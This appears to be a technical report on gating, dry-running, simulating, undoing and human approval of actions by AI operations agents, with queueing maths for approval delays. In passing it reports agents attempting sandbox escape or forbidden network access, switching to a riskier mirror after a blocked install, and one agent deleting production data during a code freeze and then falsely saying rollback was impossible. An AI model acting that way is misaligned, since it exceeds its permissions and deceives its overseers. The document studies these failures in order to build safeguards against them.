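On this workload, the stricter gate stopped or held 233 more unsafe actions and interrupted only 23 more safe ones. That trade looks favourable, but it depends on the share of actions that are unsafe, which was 43% in this test. If only 1% of an operations agent's proposals were unsafe and both gates kept the same error rates, the stricter gate would intervene on about 28 more unsafe actions and 208 more safe ones in every 10,000 proposals. That is roughly seven safe actions interrupted for each additional unsafe one caught, which may still be worthwhile if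 the unsafe actions destroy data, but much less so if they are failed restarts.

The gate intervened on only 34 of 43 attempts to escape a sandbox or reach a forbidden network. Tripathi and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to incomplete classification of commands. They built the workload themselves and report no uncertainty intervals, so the results may not carry over to other systems. Still, the misses suggest that improving the list of actions can prevent errors that no later check will find.

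Holds are more of a burden than checks because they take up a person's attention. Taneja and Weber tested their company's gate on an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 as it installed 53 skills, which are packages of written instructions for agents. The gate interrupted the agent 170 times, or 3.2 times per skill. In 23 of the 53 installations, the agent tried an action that the gate never lets run unattended, such as downloading a script and executing it in one step. The gate stopped it each time. Taneja and Weber had chosen skills whose instructions contain such an action, so the share would be lower in ordinary work.

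This workload depends heavily on the operator's policy. Of the 170 interruptions, 145 concerned the general class of shell commands. If the operator lets that class run unattended, 25 interruptions remain, or 0.5 per skill. Of these, 22 are refusals, so a person would receive three requests across all 53 skills, compared with 148 under the strict policy. However, the general class also includes every command that the gate's rules don't recognise, so letting it run unattended removes the protection against dangerous commands that nobody has listed.

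Taneja and Weber audited 50 of the holds and found that the gate had classified 49 correctly. Their policies are examples, and they did not survey what real operators would choose.

### After a refusal

A refusal leaves the fault in place, so the agent has to propose something else. If each new proposal takes *d* minutes and the gate refuses a share *r* of proposals at random, retries add *d* × *r* / (1 − *r*) minutes to the average incident. If a new proposal takes five minutes, retries add 1.25 minutes when the gate refuses a fifth of proposals and five minutes when it refuses half.

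A real gate refuses the same action consistently. If it refuses to roll back the checkout at 14:15, it will refuse again at 14:20, and retries will not help if only a rollback can repair the service. The agent's second attempt can also be riskier than its first. In Taneja and Weber's experiment, the gate held an ordinary installation command for routine review, and the agent then tried to install the same program through a third-party mirror. The gate classified this as remote code execution and blocked it. A less careful gate might have held the first attempt but allowed the riskier second one.

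Sigdel and Baral's test shows what can happen when nobody looks for another way to complete a task. They replayed recorded sequences of tool calls, with deliberate errors and unsafe calls mixed in, under five sets of rules, with 45 runs for each set. With no rules, 16 runs completed their task within budget and without a violation. Format checks and a list of permitted tools blocked none of the unsafe calls, and 16 runs still succeeded. Adding limits on arguments and budgets blocked 60% of the unsafe calls but left only six successful runs. Adding approvals and the removal of secrets from outputs as well blocked 68% and left three successful runs, although there are too few data to tell these last two sets of rules apart.

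The strict rules also reduced retries, from 3.8 calls per necessary call to 1.4, though this was partly because some runs ended early, not because they were more efficient. The replay did not include a language model that could respond to a refusal with a better proposal, so Sigdel and Baral's success rates are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for a capable agent.

A refusal does less damage if it comes with a reason and a permitted alternative. If the agent still finds no acceptable action, a person has to take over. Podala Narasimha's circuit breaker therefore opens after repeated refusals, after repeated failed repairs, or when a change does not improve the signal that triggered the alert.

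### Whether safety has to cost utility

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) argues that blocking actions makes an agent less useful mainly because the agent has no way to recover. In the Soteria system, the agent writes a branching plan before it acts. An automated prover checks that each tool call will have valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path through it obeys the written policies. If the proof fails, the agent repairs the plan and tries again, up to eight times. During execution, a monitor checks each call and blocks any that would break a rule. After a block, the agent can look for another branch in the rest of the plan.

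In tests with four language models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service, and file and document handling, Soteria committed no policy violations. Its average success rate, counting only tasks completed without a violation, was 1.7 times that of the best competing method. Comparing all completed tasks, with or without violations, better shows whether safety reduces utility. The table gives these percentages for the unguarded model, followed by Soteria.

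| Model | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Files and documents (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48 → 60 | 27 → 35 | 12 → 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52 → 62 | 38 → 46 | 14 → 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58 → 70 | 39 → 56 | 16 → 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 → 88 | 54 → 90 | 30 → 19 |

In customer service, every model completed more tasks with the guard than without it. In the longer file tasks, two of the four models completed fewer, although the drop was only three of 43 tasks for Haiku and five for Opus.

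Much of the gain seems to come from planning. On the airline tasks, He and colleagues tested two of the models with a plan but no proof or monitor, and this version achieved about half of the improvement. Guardrails without a plan did less well. Three competing guardrails reduced Opus's completion of retail tasks from 54% to between 35% and 45%, though some guardrails raised completion on the airline tasks. The extra planning raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80, but the file tasks became cheaper because the agent wasted fewer steps.

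So safety doesn't always reduce utility, at least where people can write down the rules and approved procedures in advance. He and colleagues needed 24 to 41 formal rules per domain. A language model drafted them and people checked them, which took a few hours per domain. While auditing the results, they still found and corrected missing or wrong rules. "No violations" means that no call broke the final rules. A harmful action that no rule covers would not count as a violation.

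Some operations policies would fit this form well. An airline rule requires the agent to check that no flight has departed before it cancels a booking, and a similar rule could require it to check that a standby database is up to date before a failover. Soteria can also require a later step, such as confirming recovery after a rollback. A gate that examines one action at a time cannot enforce such a requirement. But these rules cannot establish that a rollback will end a given incident.

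The proofs also depend on tools behaving as described. When a result contradicts a tool's description, Soteria aborts the task because its proofs no longer hold. Such contradictions are likely during an outage, for instance when a restart command reports success but the service stays down. An operator using this design for incident response would need a person ready to take over when a task aborts.

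## Rewriting an action into a dry run before execution

Soteria's proofs rely on written descriptions of what each tool does. A gate can also get a prediction from the system that would carry out the action, by sending it a dry-run version of the command, which changes nothing. At 14:15 in the checkout incident, the agent asks to return the service to its previous version. The gate intercepts the command and sends the dry-run version to Kubernetes, which works out the service's new configuration and returns it without saving it. The gate then compares the result with the current configuration and the operator's rules. It might immediately allow a change to the checkout's software version, hold one that also touched the payment service, and refuse one that left the checkout with no running copies.

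This comparison can expose a mistake that isn't visible in the command. Suppose an engineer raised the checkout's memory limit at 14:08 to try to speed it up. Kubernetes records that change as a new revision, so the "previous" revision is now the faulty 14:00 release with its old memory limit. The agent's command looks like an ordinary rollback but would reinstall the faulty code. The dry-run result shows the same software version before and after, so a rule that every rollback must change the version would block the rollback.

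The gate itself has to send both the dry run and the real command. Kubernetes requires the same permissions for both, so an agent that can do its own dry runs could also skip them. The gate also needs a rule for commands that have no dry-run form. For example, the Kubernetes API reference describes an experimental option that force-deletes corrupted objects, skips the usual checks and cannot be combined with a dry run. A cautious rule would be to refuse such a command or hold it for a person to review.

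### What a dry run checks

In a client-side dry run, the command-line tool prints the request without sending it, so the server checks nothing. In a server-side dry run, according to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019), the server fills in default values, validates the object and passes it through the admission controllers, which are programs that can alter or reject a request. It then returns the final object without saving it.

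Admission controllers can enforce the operator's own rules. Podala Narasimha's example policy applies only to requests from agents' accounts and forbids deleting workloads, scaling them to zero or modifying the parts of the cluster that run Kubernetes and the agents themselves. A dry run would return the policy's refusal, including its advice to submit a reviewed change request instead of deleting a workload. The server also enforces the policy on an agent that bypasses the gate with a stolen credential.

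A check can have side effects. Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, the design document for dry runs, cites the quota controller, which updates the remaining allowance while it checks a request. Without a special case for dry runs, each preview would use up quota without creating anything. The server therefore processes a dry run only if every admission controller has declared that it has no side effects in that mode. One outdated controller can make previews unavailable, so the operator should decide beforehand whether the gate then holds actions or lets them run.

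By default, the Kubernetes server drops any field name it doesn't recognise and returns a warning, so an agent that misspells "replicas", the field for the number of running copies, could get a successful preview of a change that does nothing. A strict setting makes the server reject such requests. The Kubernetes command-line tool uses this setting by default, but a gate that calls the server directly has to specify it.

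Dry runs are less reliable for repairs that change several objects. Kubernetes cannot apply such changes as a single transaction, so the client sends a series of requests. A dry run stores nothing, so the server checks the second request as if the first had never happened, and may reject a step that would have worked in the real sequence. A sequence that passes the dry run can also stop halfway during execution. Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026), in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, list partly applied changes among the failures that can leave a service looking healthy when it is unsafe.

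Plan-and-apply tools such as Terraform manage infrastructure from configuration files and can preview changes to many resources together. Terraform reads the current state of the resources, compares it with the configuration and lists what it would create, change, replace or destroy. The operator can save this plan and apply exactly those changes later. Terraform rejects a saved plan if its own record of the infrastructure has changed in the meantime, but that record may not include changes people made by other means. The plan is particularly useful for spotting replacements, since replacing a database destroys the old one. However, planning generally doesn't submit the changes to the cloud provider, so a missing permission or an exhausted quota may appear only when the operator applies the plan.

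### What a dry run misses

In a server-side dry run, Kubernetes' controllers don't act on the change, no containers start, and the server doesn't contact external systems, according to the documentation of Knative, software for running services on Kubernetes. A rollback to a software image that doesn't exist would therefore pass. Agents do make this mistake. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that repairs cloud services. They instruct it to do dry runs where possible, but they still give an invented image name as an example of its faulty changes.

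A dry run also cannot show whether the old version can read orders that customers have placed since 14:00, or how it will behave under load. If all copies of the checkout restart with empty caches, they may send so many queries to the database that pages become even slower. A dry run can miss the effects of a deletion too, because other programs start cleaning up only after Kubernetes has marked the object for deletion.

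A dry run probably helps most by catching valid commands that have the wrong target or an unexpectedly large effect, such as a restart whose search term matches 40 services when the agent meant one. Invalid requests are the easiest errors to catch, but catching them usually helps little because the server would have rejected the real command before changing anything. The exception is a repair with several steps, where a dry run can reveal an invalid third step before the first two have run.

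### What rewriting can and cannot enforce

Dry-run rewriting resembles an edit automaton, a formal model of a monitor that Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied in 2005. An edit automaton can suppress an action, insert another and later reinsert the original, whereas simpler monitors can only stop a program that is about to break a rule. In the checkout incident, the gate suppresses the rollback, inserts the dry run and then reinserts the rollback if the result is acceptable.

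A gate on irreversible actions is nevertheless weaker than an edit automaton. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) illustrates this with a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton can hold back the payment until the confirmation arrives, then release both. A gate that must decide before each payment cannot enforce the rule, because a payment it allows may never be confirmed, and blocking one may interrupt a sequence that would have complied.

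An operations team might require that an agent eventually move traffic back to a server after moving it away. A gate could enforce this by holding the first move until the agent requests the second, but the traffic needs to move during the incident.

Ray proves that such gates can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation becomes certain at a definite point in the sequence of actions, such as "Never restart more than three services within ten minutes." The gate must also be able to track the relevant history. Letting the gate substitute one action for another does not let it enforce any additional rules.

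A dry run adds information about the particular action. Ray also considers a gate that must separate harmful proposals from harmless ones and may miss only a fixed share of the harmful ones. More information never raises the lowest false-block rate such a gate can achieve, but it lowers that rate only if it helps distinguish harmful proposals from harmless ones. If the preview shows "one service changed" for both good and bad rollbacks, it adds delay without improving the decision.

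This result assumes that the gate doesn't influence what the agent proposes next. An agent that sees the preview and corrects its command violates that assumption. Ray shows that records of an agent working without a gate may then not be enough to predict how well it will do with one, so an operator would have to run the agent with the gate to find out.

### Approving one exact action

In the checkout incident, the automated checks finish at 14:16 and the engineer approves the rollback at 14:24. By then the preview is eight minutes old, and a colleague may have changed the service. The gate therefore has to make sure that it executes the action the engineer approved and that the reasons for approving it still hold.

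UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* recommend that people approve a fully specified request, with its targets, values, timing and preconditions, and never a goal such as "fix the checkout", because approving a goal lets the agent choose any way of reaching it. The slides cite a July 2025 incident in which an agent with production credentials ran a destructive database change during a code freeze and erased records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. Nobody had seen the exact change before it ran. The agent then claimed that a rollback was impossible, but a restore worked, which is a good reason not to rely on an agent's account of what is reversible.

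The approval in the slides, like those in Podala Narasimha's design, carries a fingerprint of the request and expires, here after 15 minutes. It also contains the approver's identity and a single-use random number, which prevents the agent from repeating an action if it received no reply the first time, another of the failures that Erman and colleagues list. Just before execution, the program checks the preconditions again, much as ARBITER does. If one has changed, the program stops, reports the current state and prepares a new request.

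For the checkout, the preconditions could be that the 14:00 release is still running, that nobody has changed the format of stored orders, and that a fresh dry run gives the same result. When comparing the two dry runs, the gate should ignore fields that the server regenerates each time, such as timestamps. This leaves a short gap between the check and the execution, which Kubernetes can close for the object being changed, because each object has a version number and the server rejects an update that carries an outdated one.

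Too many preconditions cause false holds. Suppose the approval also covers the number of running copies, and the autoscaler changes that number at random, once every ten minutes on average. If the engineer takes eight minutes to approve, the chance of at least one change in that time is 1 − *e*^(−0.8), or 55%, so more than half of the approvals would already be void when given. The approval should cover only the facts that would change the engineer's decision.

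### Simulating the effects

A simulator can predict some of what a dry run misses, because it calculates how the system behaves after the change. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of gate on simulations of a power grid and of battery storage in buildings. SiLR applies each proposed action to a copy of the simulated grid and calculates which lines would be overloaded and by how much. It allows the action only if no new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than about 5%. Each check takes 17.5 to 30 milliseconds.

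The rule is designed for systems that are already failing. A gate that allows only actions predicted to end the failure will block the first step of any repair that needs more than one. In 24 grid scenarios of this kind, with five runs each, the agent never recovered with such a gate. It recovered in all 120 runs with SiLR and in 96 with a gate that checked only the total overload.

The total has the same weakness as a single risk score. If two lines are overloaded by 10 units each and an action changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1 units, the total falls from 20 to 19.1, but one overload nearly doubles. Zhou and colleagues prove that any gate based on a single score will accept some harmful trade-off of this kind. A gate for the checkout should therefore compare predicted effects service by service, so that a faster checkout can't offset a failing payment system.

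SiLR's 5% allowance applies to each action separately, so eight successive actions could increase an overload by 48%. The gate also can't supply good proposals. In one building scenario, it admitted everything one of the language models proposed, but the model still stalled before completing the repair.

More importantly, the guarantee holds only if the real system responds exactly as the simulator predicts. In these tests the "live" system was itself a simulation, so the predictions were always right and the results don't show how much damage a wrong prediction would do. Power engineers already run physical models before changing the grid. An online shop is unlikely to have an equally accurate model of how its customers, caches and databases would react to a rollback. A sandbox like GuardedAct's can replace part of such a model, but it has to start real software for each trial.

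### Acting first and undoing failures

STRATUS relies mainly on undoing mistakes. The agent records the current state, runs up to 20 commands and then calculates a severity score from alerts, breaches of service targets and unhealthy machines. If the score has risen, a separate component undoes the commands in reverse order. STRATUS rejects commands it can't undo or rewrites them into ones it can, for example by turning a file deletion into a move to a backup volume.

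With this approach, the delay comes from failed attempts rather than from waiting beforehand. Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that injects faults into cloud applications.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems repaired, of 13 | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after undoing failed repairs | 9 | 812 seconds |
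| Retries without undoing them | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| Makes only one attempt | 2 | 73 seconds |

The agent was more successful and faster when it undid failed repairs before retrying, because failed repairs had left the system harder to fix. But the full version took more than 13 minutes on average, while the single-attempt version would have handed 11 of the 13 incidents to a person after little more than a minute. If an engineer is available, handing over early may end some incidents sooner.

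On 18 problems from ITBench, another benchmark, STRATUS repaired half with or without undoing, in about 29 minutes on average. In eight of these problems, restarting the affected program removed the injected fault, so the agent seldom needed to undo anything. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarts might not work against persistent faults such as a wrong configuration.

They also prove that the severity score never ends up above its starting level, but the proof covers only the moments between sequences of commands. In one of their examples, a bad software image raises the score from 15 to 30, and customers would experience that peak before the undo brings the score back to 15.

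The proof also assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that an undo restores the earlier state exactly. An engineer working on the same service could violate the first assumption, and Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo is difficult for data inside applications and interactions with external systems. The severity score is a weighted sum, so a repair that cleared several minor alerts but caused a new failure in the payment service could still count as an improvement.

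The next table shows how each approach would handle some possible mistakes in the checkout incident.

| Mistake | Server-side dry run | Simulation | Acting and undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "previous" version is the faulty release | Reveals it | Reveals it | Wastes one attempt |
| The command matches 40 services instead of one | Reveals it | Reveals it | Restarts 40 services before the undo |
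| The software image doesn't exist | Misses it | Reveals it if the simulator covers image downloads | New copies fail to start until the undo |
| The old version overloads the database | Misses it | Reveals it if the simulator models load accurately | Users wait until the undo |
| The old version can't read recent orders | Misses it | Reveals it if the simulator includes the stored data | Restores the new version but not the lost sales |
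| An engineer changes the service in the meantime | Misses it without a fresh check | Misses it without a fresh check | May erase the engineer's change |

A dry run can catch an action aimed at the wrong target before it affects anyone, and an undo limits the damage from problems that appear only under load. Human approval is therefore most valuable for actions that pass the dry run but cannot be reliably undone.

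### Measuring what a dry run contributes

The experiments on STRATUS, SiLR and GuardedAct do not isolate the effect of dry-run rewriting on time to mitigate. STRATUS combines dry runs with undoing, but its experiments switch off only the retries and the undo. SiLR's tests compare rules for admitting an action, and GuardedAct's evaluate a sandbox. Evidence on agents in operations is thin in general. In *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, Balasubramanian (2026) mapped 1,794 studies of reliability and scalability and identified dependable agentic operations as one of the main gaps.

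An experiment to fill this gap would give the same agent the same injected faults under four conditions:

1. The gate executes each command directly.
2. The gate pauses for as long as a dry run takes and asks the agent to confirm the command, without giving it any new information.
3. The gate does a dry run and shows the result to the agent, which decides whether to proceed.
4. The gate does a dry run, shows the agent the result and also applies the operator's rules to it.

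The second condition is needed because an agent may correct a mistake just by reconsidering the action. The difference between the second and third conditions measures the value of the preview, and the difference between the third and fourth measures the value of enforcing rules on it. Undo should be available in all four conditions or in none. If the rules hold an action for human review, the experiment should add the same simulated wait in every run, so that differences between reviewers don't obscure the result.

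Besides time to mitigate, the researchers should report unresolved incidents, failed repairs, false holds and additional calls to the language model. The results depend heavily on the mix of faults, since a test made up of wrong targets would favour dry runs and one made up of overloads would make them look useless. Reporting results separately for each kind of mistake would let operators apply them to their own incidents.

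A dry run could save time on average even if it rarely prevents a mistake. Suppose it adds five seconds per action, mostly for the language model to read the result. If each mistake it prevents would have wasted 20 minutes, the dry run saves time on average if it prevents a mistake in more than 0.4% of actions. If each mistake would have wasted only 30 seconds, the threshold is 17%.

Detecting the benefit of a dry run would take many more incidents than the 13 in STRATUS's main experiment. If 20% of incidents involved a harmful action without a dry run and 10% did with one, each condition would need about 200 independent incidents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If dry runs reduced the share only to 15%, each condition would need about 900.

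## Estimating the delay that human approval adds

A dry run takes seconds, but a person usually needs minutes to approve an action. Whether approval still reduces the average time to mitigate depends on six quantities.

### When approval saves time

Suppose the agent proposes a rollback, and the gate can either run it immediately or hold it for the on-call engineer. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong and *L* the number of minutes a wrong action adds to the incident. If the gate runs every proposal immediately, wrong actions add an average of *p* × *L* minutes per proposal.

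If the gate holds every proposal, each one waits *D* minutes for an answer. The engineer catches a share *q* of the wrong actions, so the ones she misses add only *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* minutes. She also rejects a share *f* of the good actions by mistake, and each of these rejections adds *R* minutes while the agent prepares another proposal and waits for approval again. The difference between the two averages is

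minutes saved by approval = *p* × *q* × *L* − *D* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R*

With the invented inputs *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.7, *D* = 10 minutes, *f* = 0.05 and *R* = 15 minutes, approval adds 10.6 minutes per proposal, almost all of it waiting. If a wrong action lengthens an incident by *L* = 60 minutes, approval saves 8.4 minutes per proposal, a net loss of 2.2 minutes. At *L* = 120 minutes it saves 16.8, a net gain of 6.2. Approval breaks even when *L* is about 76 minutes.

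Automatic undo changes this result more than a better reviewer does. If undo cuts *L* to five minutes, even a reviewer who catches every mistake saves only one minute per proposal, which does not justify a ten-minute wait.

The inputs *p* and *L* are easy to get wrong. *p* should describe only the actions that reach the reviewer, rather than everything the agent proposes. If automated checks have already stopped most of the wrong actions, the reviewer has fewer left to catch. *L* should be the average loss from the mistakes that reviewers catch. If they mostly notice minor, obvious errors and miss the serious ones, an average over all mistakes makes approval look better than it is.

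### How long people take to answer

Published measurements mostly show how quickly an engineer arrives, not how quickly she approves an action. *What does good incident management look like?* reports a delay of four to five minutes between an alert and the first human message, based on more than 100,000 incidents. The vendor calculated each customer's median delay, then took the median across customers. Overnight, the delay was nearly twice as long.

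Adding a five-minute review gives a *D* of roughly ten minutes by day and 14 at night. If a wrong action loses 90 minutes and the other inputs stay as above, approval saves two minutes by day and loses two at night. Approval may still be worth keeping overnight, because a wrong action may run for longer before anyone notices it, which raises *L*.

Other figures are targets, so actual times may be longer. Google's *Being On-Call* usually allows five minutes, but 30 for less urgent services. In a Google podcast, an engineer who looked after the network linking the company's internal systems to the internet recalls having three minutes to get to a computer and start fixing the problem. GitLab's *Measuring Success* sets a target of under 15 minutes for the specialists who support its first-line engineers.

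Even a prompt approval can be too slow for some services. A service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter, so a ten-minute wait for approval during a complete outage would use up most of that time.

A request can also go to the wrong team. *DeepTriage* (2020), a study of how Microsoft assigns incidents, describes incidents that passed through several teams before reaching the right one, since there can be hundreds or thousands of teams to choose from. If each new team takes another four or five minutes to respond, two wrong assignments would roughly double the ten-minute *D*.

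### When requests queue

So far the engineer has had only one request to answer. If several agents send requests to one person, each request may have to wait for the ones ahead of it. The simplest model of this assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are long. If λ requests arrive per hour and the reviewer can handle μ per hour, then

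mean wait before review = λ / (μ × (μ − λ)) hours

If reviews take five minutes on average, μ is 12 per hour. In the table, *D* includes the review time, and the break-even formula uses *L* = 120 minutes with the other inputs unchanged.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean wait | *D* | Effect of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | Saves 6.2 minutes |
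| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | Loses 3.8 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes | 60 minutes | Loses 43.8 minutes |

The wait grows much faster than the number of requests, because a reviewer who is nearly always busy has little spare time to clear a backlog. In this example, approval stops saving time at about 8.3 requests an hour. The table assumes the reviewer is already at her desk and *R* stays at 15 minutes, although a wrongly rejected action would have to queue again. Reviewers may also check less carefully when they are busy, which would lower *q*.

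*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, compares the expected wait for approval with an action's reversibility window, the time within which someone can still undo it without growing costs. If the wait is longer, the operator has to add reviewers, change which actions need approval, or block the action. Even if the average wait is shorter than the window, some requests can still take too long. At six requests an hour, the mean time from request to answer is ten minutes, but 37% of requests take longer than that and 5% take more than half an hour.

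By the formula Besanson uses, adding a second reviewer to a queue of nine requests an hour cuts the mean wait from 15 minutes to about 50 seconds. This works only if both reviewers can judge every request. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a mathematical model of people reviewing AI output, point out that the limit is often a small group of senior reviewers or specialists.

Their model also drops the assumption about review times. For random arrivals and one reviewer,

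mean wait = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *m* × (1 + *c*²) / 2

where *b* is the share of time she is busy, *m* is the mean review time and *c* is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. Exponential times have *c* = 1, which gives the 15 minutes in the table. If every review took exactly five minutes, the wait at nine requests an hour would halve to 7.5 minutes. If 90% of reviews took two minutes and the rest took 32, because the engineer had to repeat the diagnosis, the mean would still be five minutes, but the wait would rise to about 32. An operator who records only the average review time would miss this difference.

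Bad repairs that pass review can also lengthen the queue. In the example, 6% of proposals are wrong and get past the reviewer. If she spends 20 minutes cleaning up after each one, her average work per request rises only from 5 to 6.2 minutes. But at nine requests an hour, she is busy 93% of the time, and the mean wait rises from 15 minutes to about 92.

### Why bursts make waits worse

Nine requests an hour is a lot for one on-call engineer over a whole shift. Canale's simulated company needed 76 reviews a day, or about three an hour. At that rate, the mean wait would be less than two minutes if the requests arrived at random. Google limits its engineers to two incidents per 12-hour shift because an incident takes an average of six hours of work, including follow-up.

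Requests from an outage arrive in bursts, though, rather than at random. *Assess and Summarize* (2023), a study of outages at Microsoft, notes that one outage tends to affect several parts of a cloud system and lead to many incident reports. If each report starts its own agent, a failing database could produce six approval requests within a minute. With exactly five minutes per review, the last request waits 25 minutes and the average wait is 12.5. If the same six requests were spread evenly over an hour, none would wait.

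An approximation by the mathematician John Kingman adapts the formula above to uneven arrivals. It replaces the 1 in (1 + *c*²) with the squared variation of the gaps between requests, which is 1 for random arrivals. If this value is 4, the mean wait at nine requests an hour rises from 15 minutes to about 38. The wait during an outage may be even longer, because the approximation assumes that each gap is independent of the last.

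The harm can also grow faster than the queue. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), another queueing model of human review, assigns congestion a penalty that may rise more steeply with each additional task. For example, if the penalty were the square of the number of tasks, a queue that held six tasks half the time and none otherwise would have twice the average penalty of a steady queue of three. An attacker could create such a queue by triggering many alerts just before the real attack.

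Google recommends grouping alerts that come from the same condition, and a gate could do the same with approvals. If the engineer takes eight minutes to read one request that lists all six exact actions, every answer arrives after eight minutes. With separate reviews, answers would arrive after 17.5 minutes on average. However, one wrong diagnosis could lead to six wrong repairs if the actions are approved together. The gate can reduce this risk by running one of the approved actions first and continuing only if it works. It should also withdraw requests that have become unnecessary, since repairing the database may restore the other five services.

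### When nobody answers

The AWS guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* describes holding actions for approval without a time limit as a common mistake. It recommends monitoring the length of the approval queue and setting timeouts that bring in a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default.

| If nobody answers | The checkout in the meantime | Suits | Main weakness |
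|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the action blocked | Stays slow | Actions that nobody can undo | Users suffer until somebody returns |
| Page someone else | Stays slow until that person answers | Any held action | Interrupts more people, who may know the service less well |
| Apply a temporary measure | Partly recovers | Failures with a narrow, reversible way to reduce the harm | The measure may be wrong or hide evidence |

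Blocking is the usual safe default in AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. Besanson also requires refusal when no one can answer in time. In one example, an agent's purchase orders of €50,000 or more need approval, and an order lapses if no manager responds within 600 seconds. Running the action after a timeout would remove the check when reviewers are busiest.

Refusal is less safe during an outage than in purchasing, because failing to run a rollback leaves customers with a slow checkout, while a company that doesn't place an order is usually no worse off. In the queue with six requests an hour, 37% of requests would time out under a 600-second limit, or somewhat fewer once expired requests had left the queue, and many of the requests that timed out would be good repairs.

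Paging a second person when the first does not respond limits the wait and keeps the human check. Microsoft's incident system, as *DeepTriage* describes it, calls a secondary engineer if the primary does not acknowledge an urgent incident. *What does good incident management look like?* suggests that first-line engineers should miss fewer than 20% of pages. If they miss exactly 20%, and the gate pages a second person after five minutes, the average wait grows by one minute. With a 15-minute timeout, the average grows by three minutes, but one request in five waits the full 15 minutes before the gate pages the second person.

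### Acting while the request waits

An agent may be able to reduce the harm before anyone answers its request for approval. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (Tolay, June 2026) applies this idea to a gateway that protects connected devices such as cameras and medical monitors. The framework is conceptual and contains no measurements.

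In Tolay's design, a model estimates how risky a device's traffic is, and a separate controller chooses from a list of responses that people have approved in advance. Suppose a camera suddenly tries to contact many unfamiliar addresses. The controller can limit the camera's traffic immediately, while other software prepares an explanation to help the administrator confirm, narrow, extend or reverse the limit. If nobody intervenes, the controller removes the limit when it expires and checks that the removal worked.

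For critical equipment, Tolay calls for narrower limits and shorter durations, and requires either higher confidence or a person's approval for a temporary block. When the controller is very uncertain, it should only monitor the device, raise an alert or apply a narrow limit.

For the checkout, a comparable measure might be to switch off product recommendations for 15 minutes while the rollback waits for approval. If this halved the harm, a 20-minute wait would hurt customers about as much as a ten-minute wait does now. In the example with *L* = 120, the loss of 3.8 minutes would become a gain of 6.2 again, before counting any harm from the measure itself. The operator would have to count affected customers to see the benefit, because time to mitigate runs until the harm has stopped completely.

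Temporary measures need a limit on renewals, or the agent could extend one indefinitely and make it a permanent change that nobody had approved. The gate could allow one renewal and then page another person. The agent should also record the measure in the incident log, so that an engineer who sees response times improve doesn't conclude that the fault is gone.

### From approval to execution

An approval ends the delay only if the agent then carries out the action. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three language models on simulated retail tasks, such as cancelling an order. Each model worked through 100 cases twice from the same starting point, once with the action approved and once with it denied. The agents completed 293 of the 300 approved actions and executed none of the 300 denied ones.

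In four of the seven unfinished cases, the agent asked for confirmation again, although one of these requests was arguably justified because it disclosed a price difference. In the other three, it reopened decisions that the person had already made, confused two kinds of address, or lost track of an approval during a longer conversation. In a further 3,300 runs with approval, 68 actions remained unfinished, about 2%. If each led to a second 20-minute wait, the average delay would rise by less than half a minute, but approval would take twice as long for the affected incidents.

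The software that runs the model lost far more approvals in some situations. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after pausing workflows with parallel or branching steps. It saved each approval but did not schedule the approved step again. After Deng and colleagues repaired the scheduling code, all 672 actions ran. In Google's Agent Development Kit, one combined reply approving two cancellations led to only one cancellation in all three tasks they tried, but separate replies worked every time. An operator who wants to group approvals to shorten the queue should first test for this fault.

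Deng and colleagues replayed 59 public workflows built with the automation tool n8n. Four of them carried out the protected action even after the person had chosen "reject". In the agent framework Agno, four approved transfers went ahead even though a payment made during the wait meant they no longer met the condition for approval.

Deng and colleagues chose cases that were likely to cause trouble, and none involved repairing a service, so their failure rates are not estimates for operations agents. The faults are still worth looking for, because an engineer who has approved a rollback may assume that it is running. If she discovers ten minutes later that it never started, the incident has lasted ten minutes longer, and a log of approval times would not include this delay.

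A long wait can itself cause this failure. AWS warns that an agent on its AgentCore platform may stop answering health checks if it waits for a reviewer in the wrong way, and that the platform then ends the session after 15 minutes, so no agent would be left to act on a later approval. AWS recommends logging when the reviewer receives and responds to the request. For incident repair, the gate should also log when the action starts and when its effect appears, and it should page the engineer if an approved action has not started within about a minute.

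## Setting how often the agent asks a person

In the formula for the value of approval, the reviewer's catch rate, *q*, is constant. In practice, *q* depends on the information in each request and on how many requests she has already answered. If frequent requests make her less careful, sending more of them can let more harmful actions through.

### What the request shows

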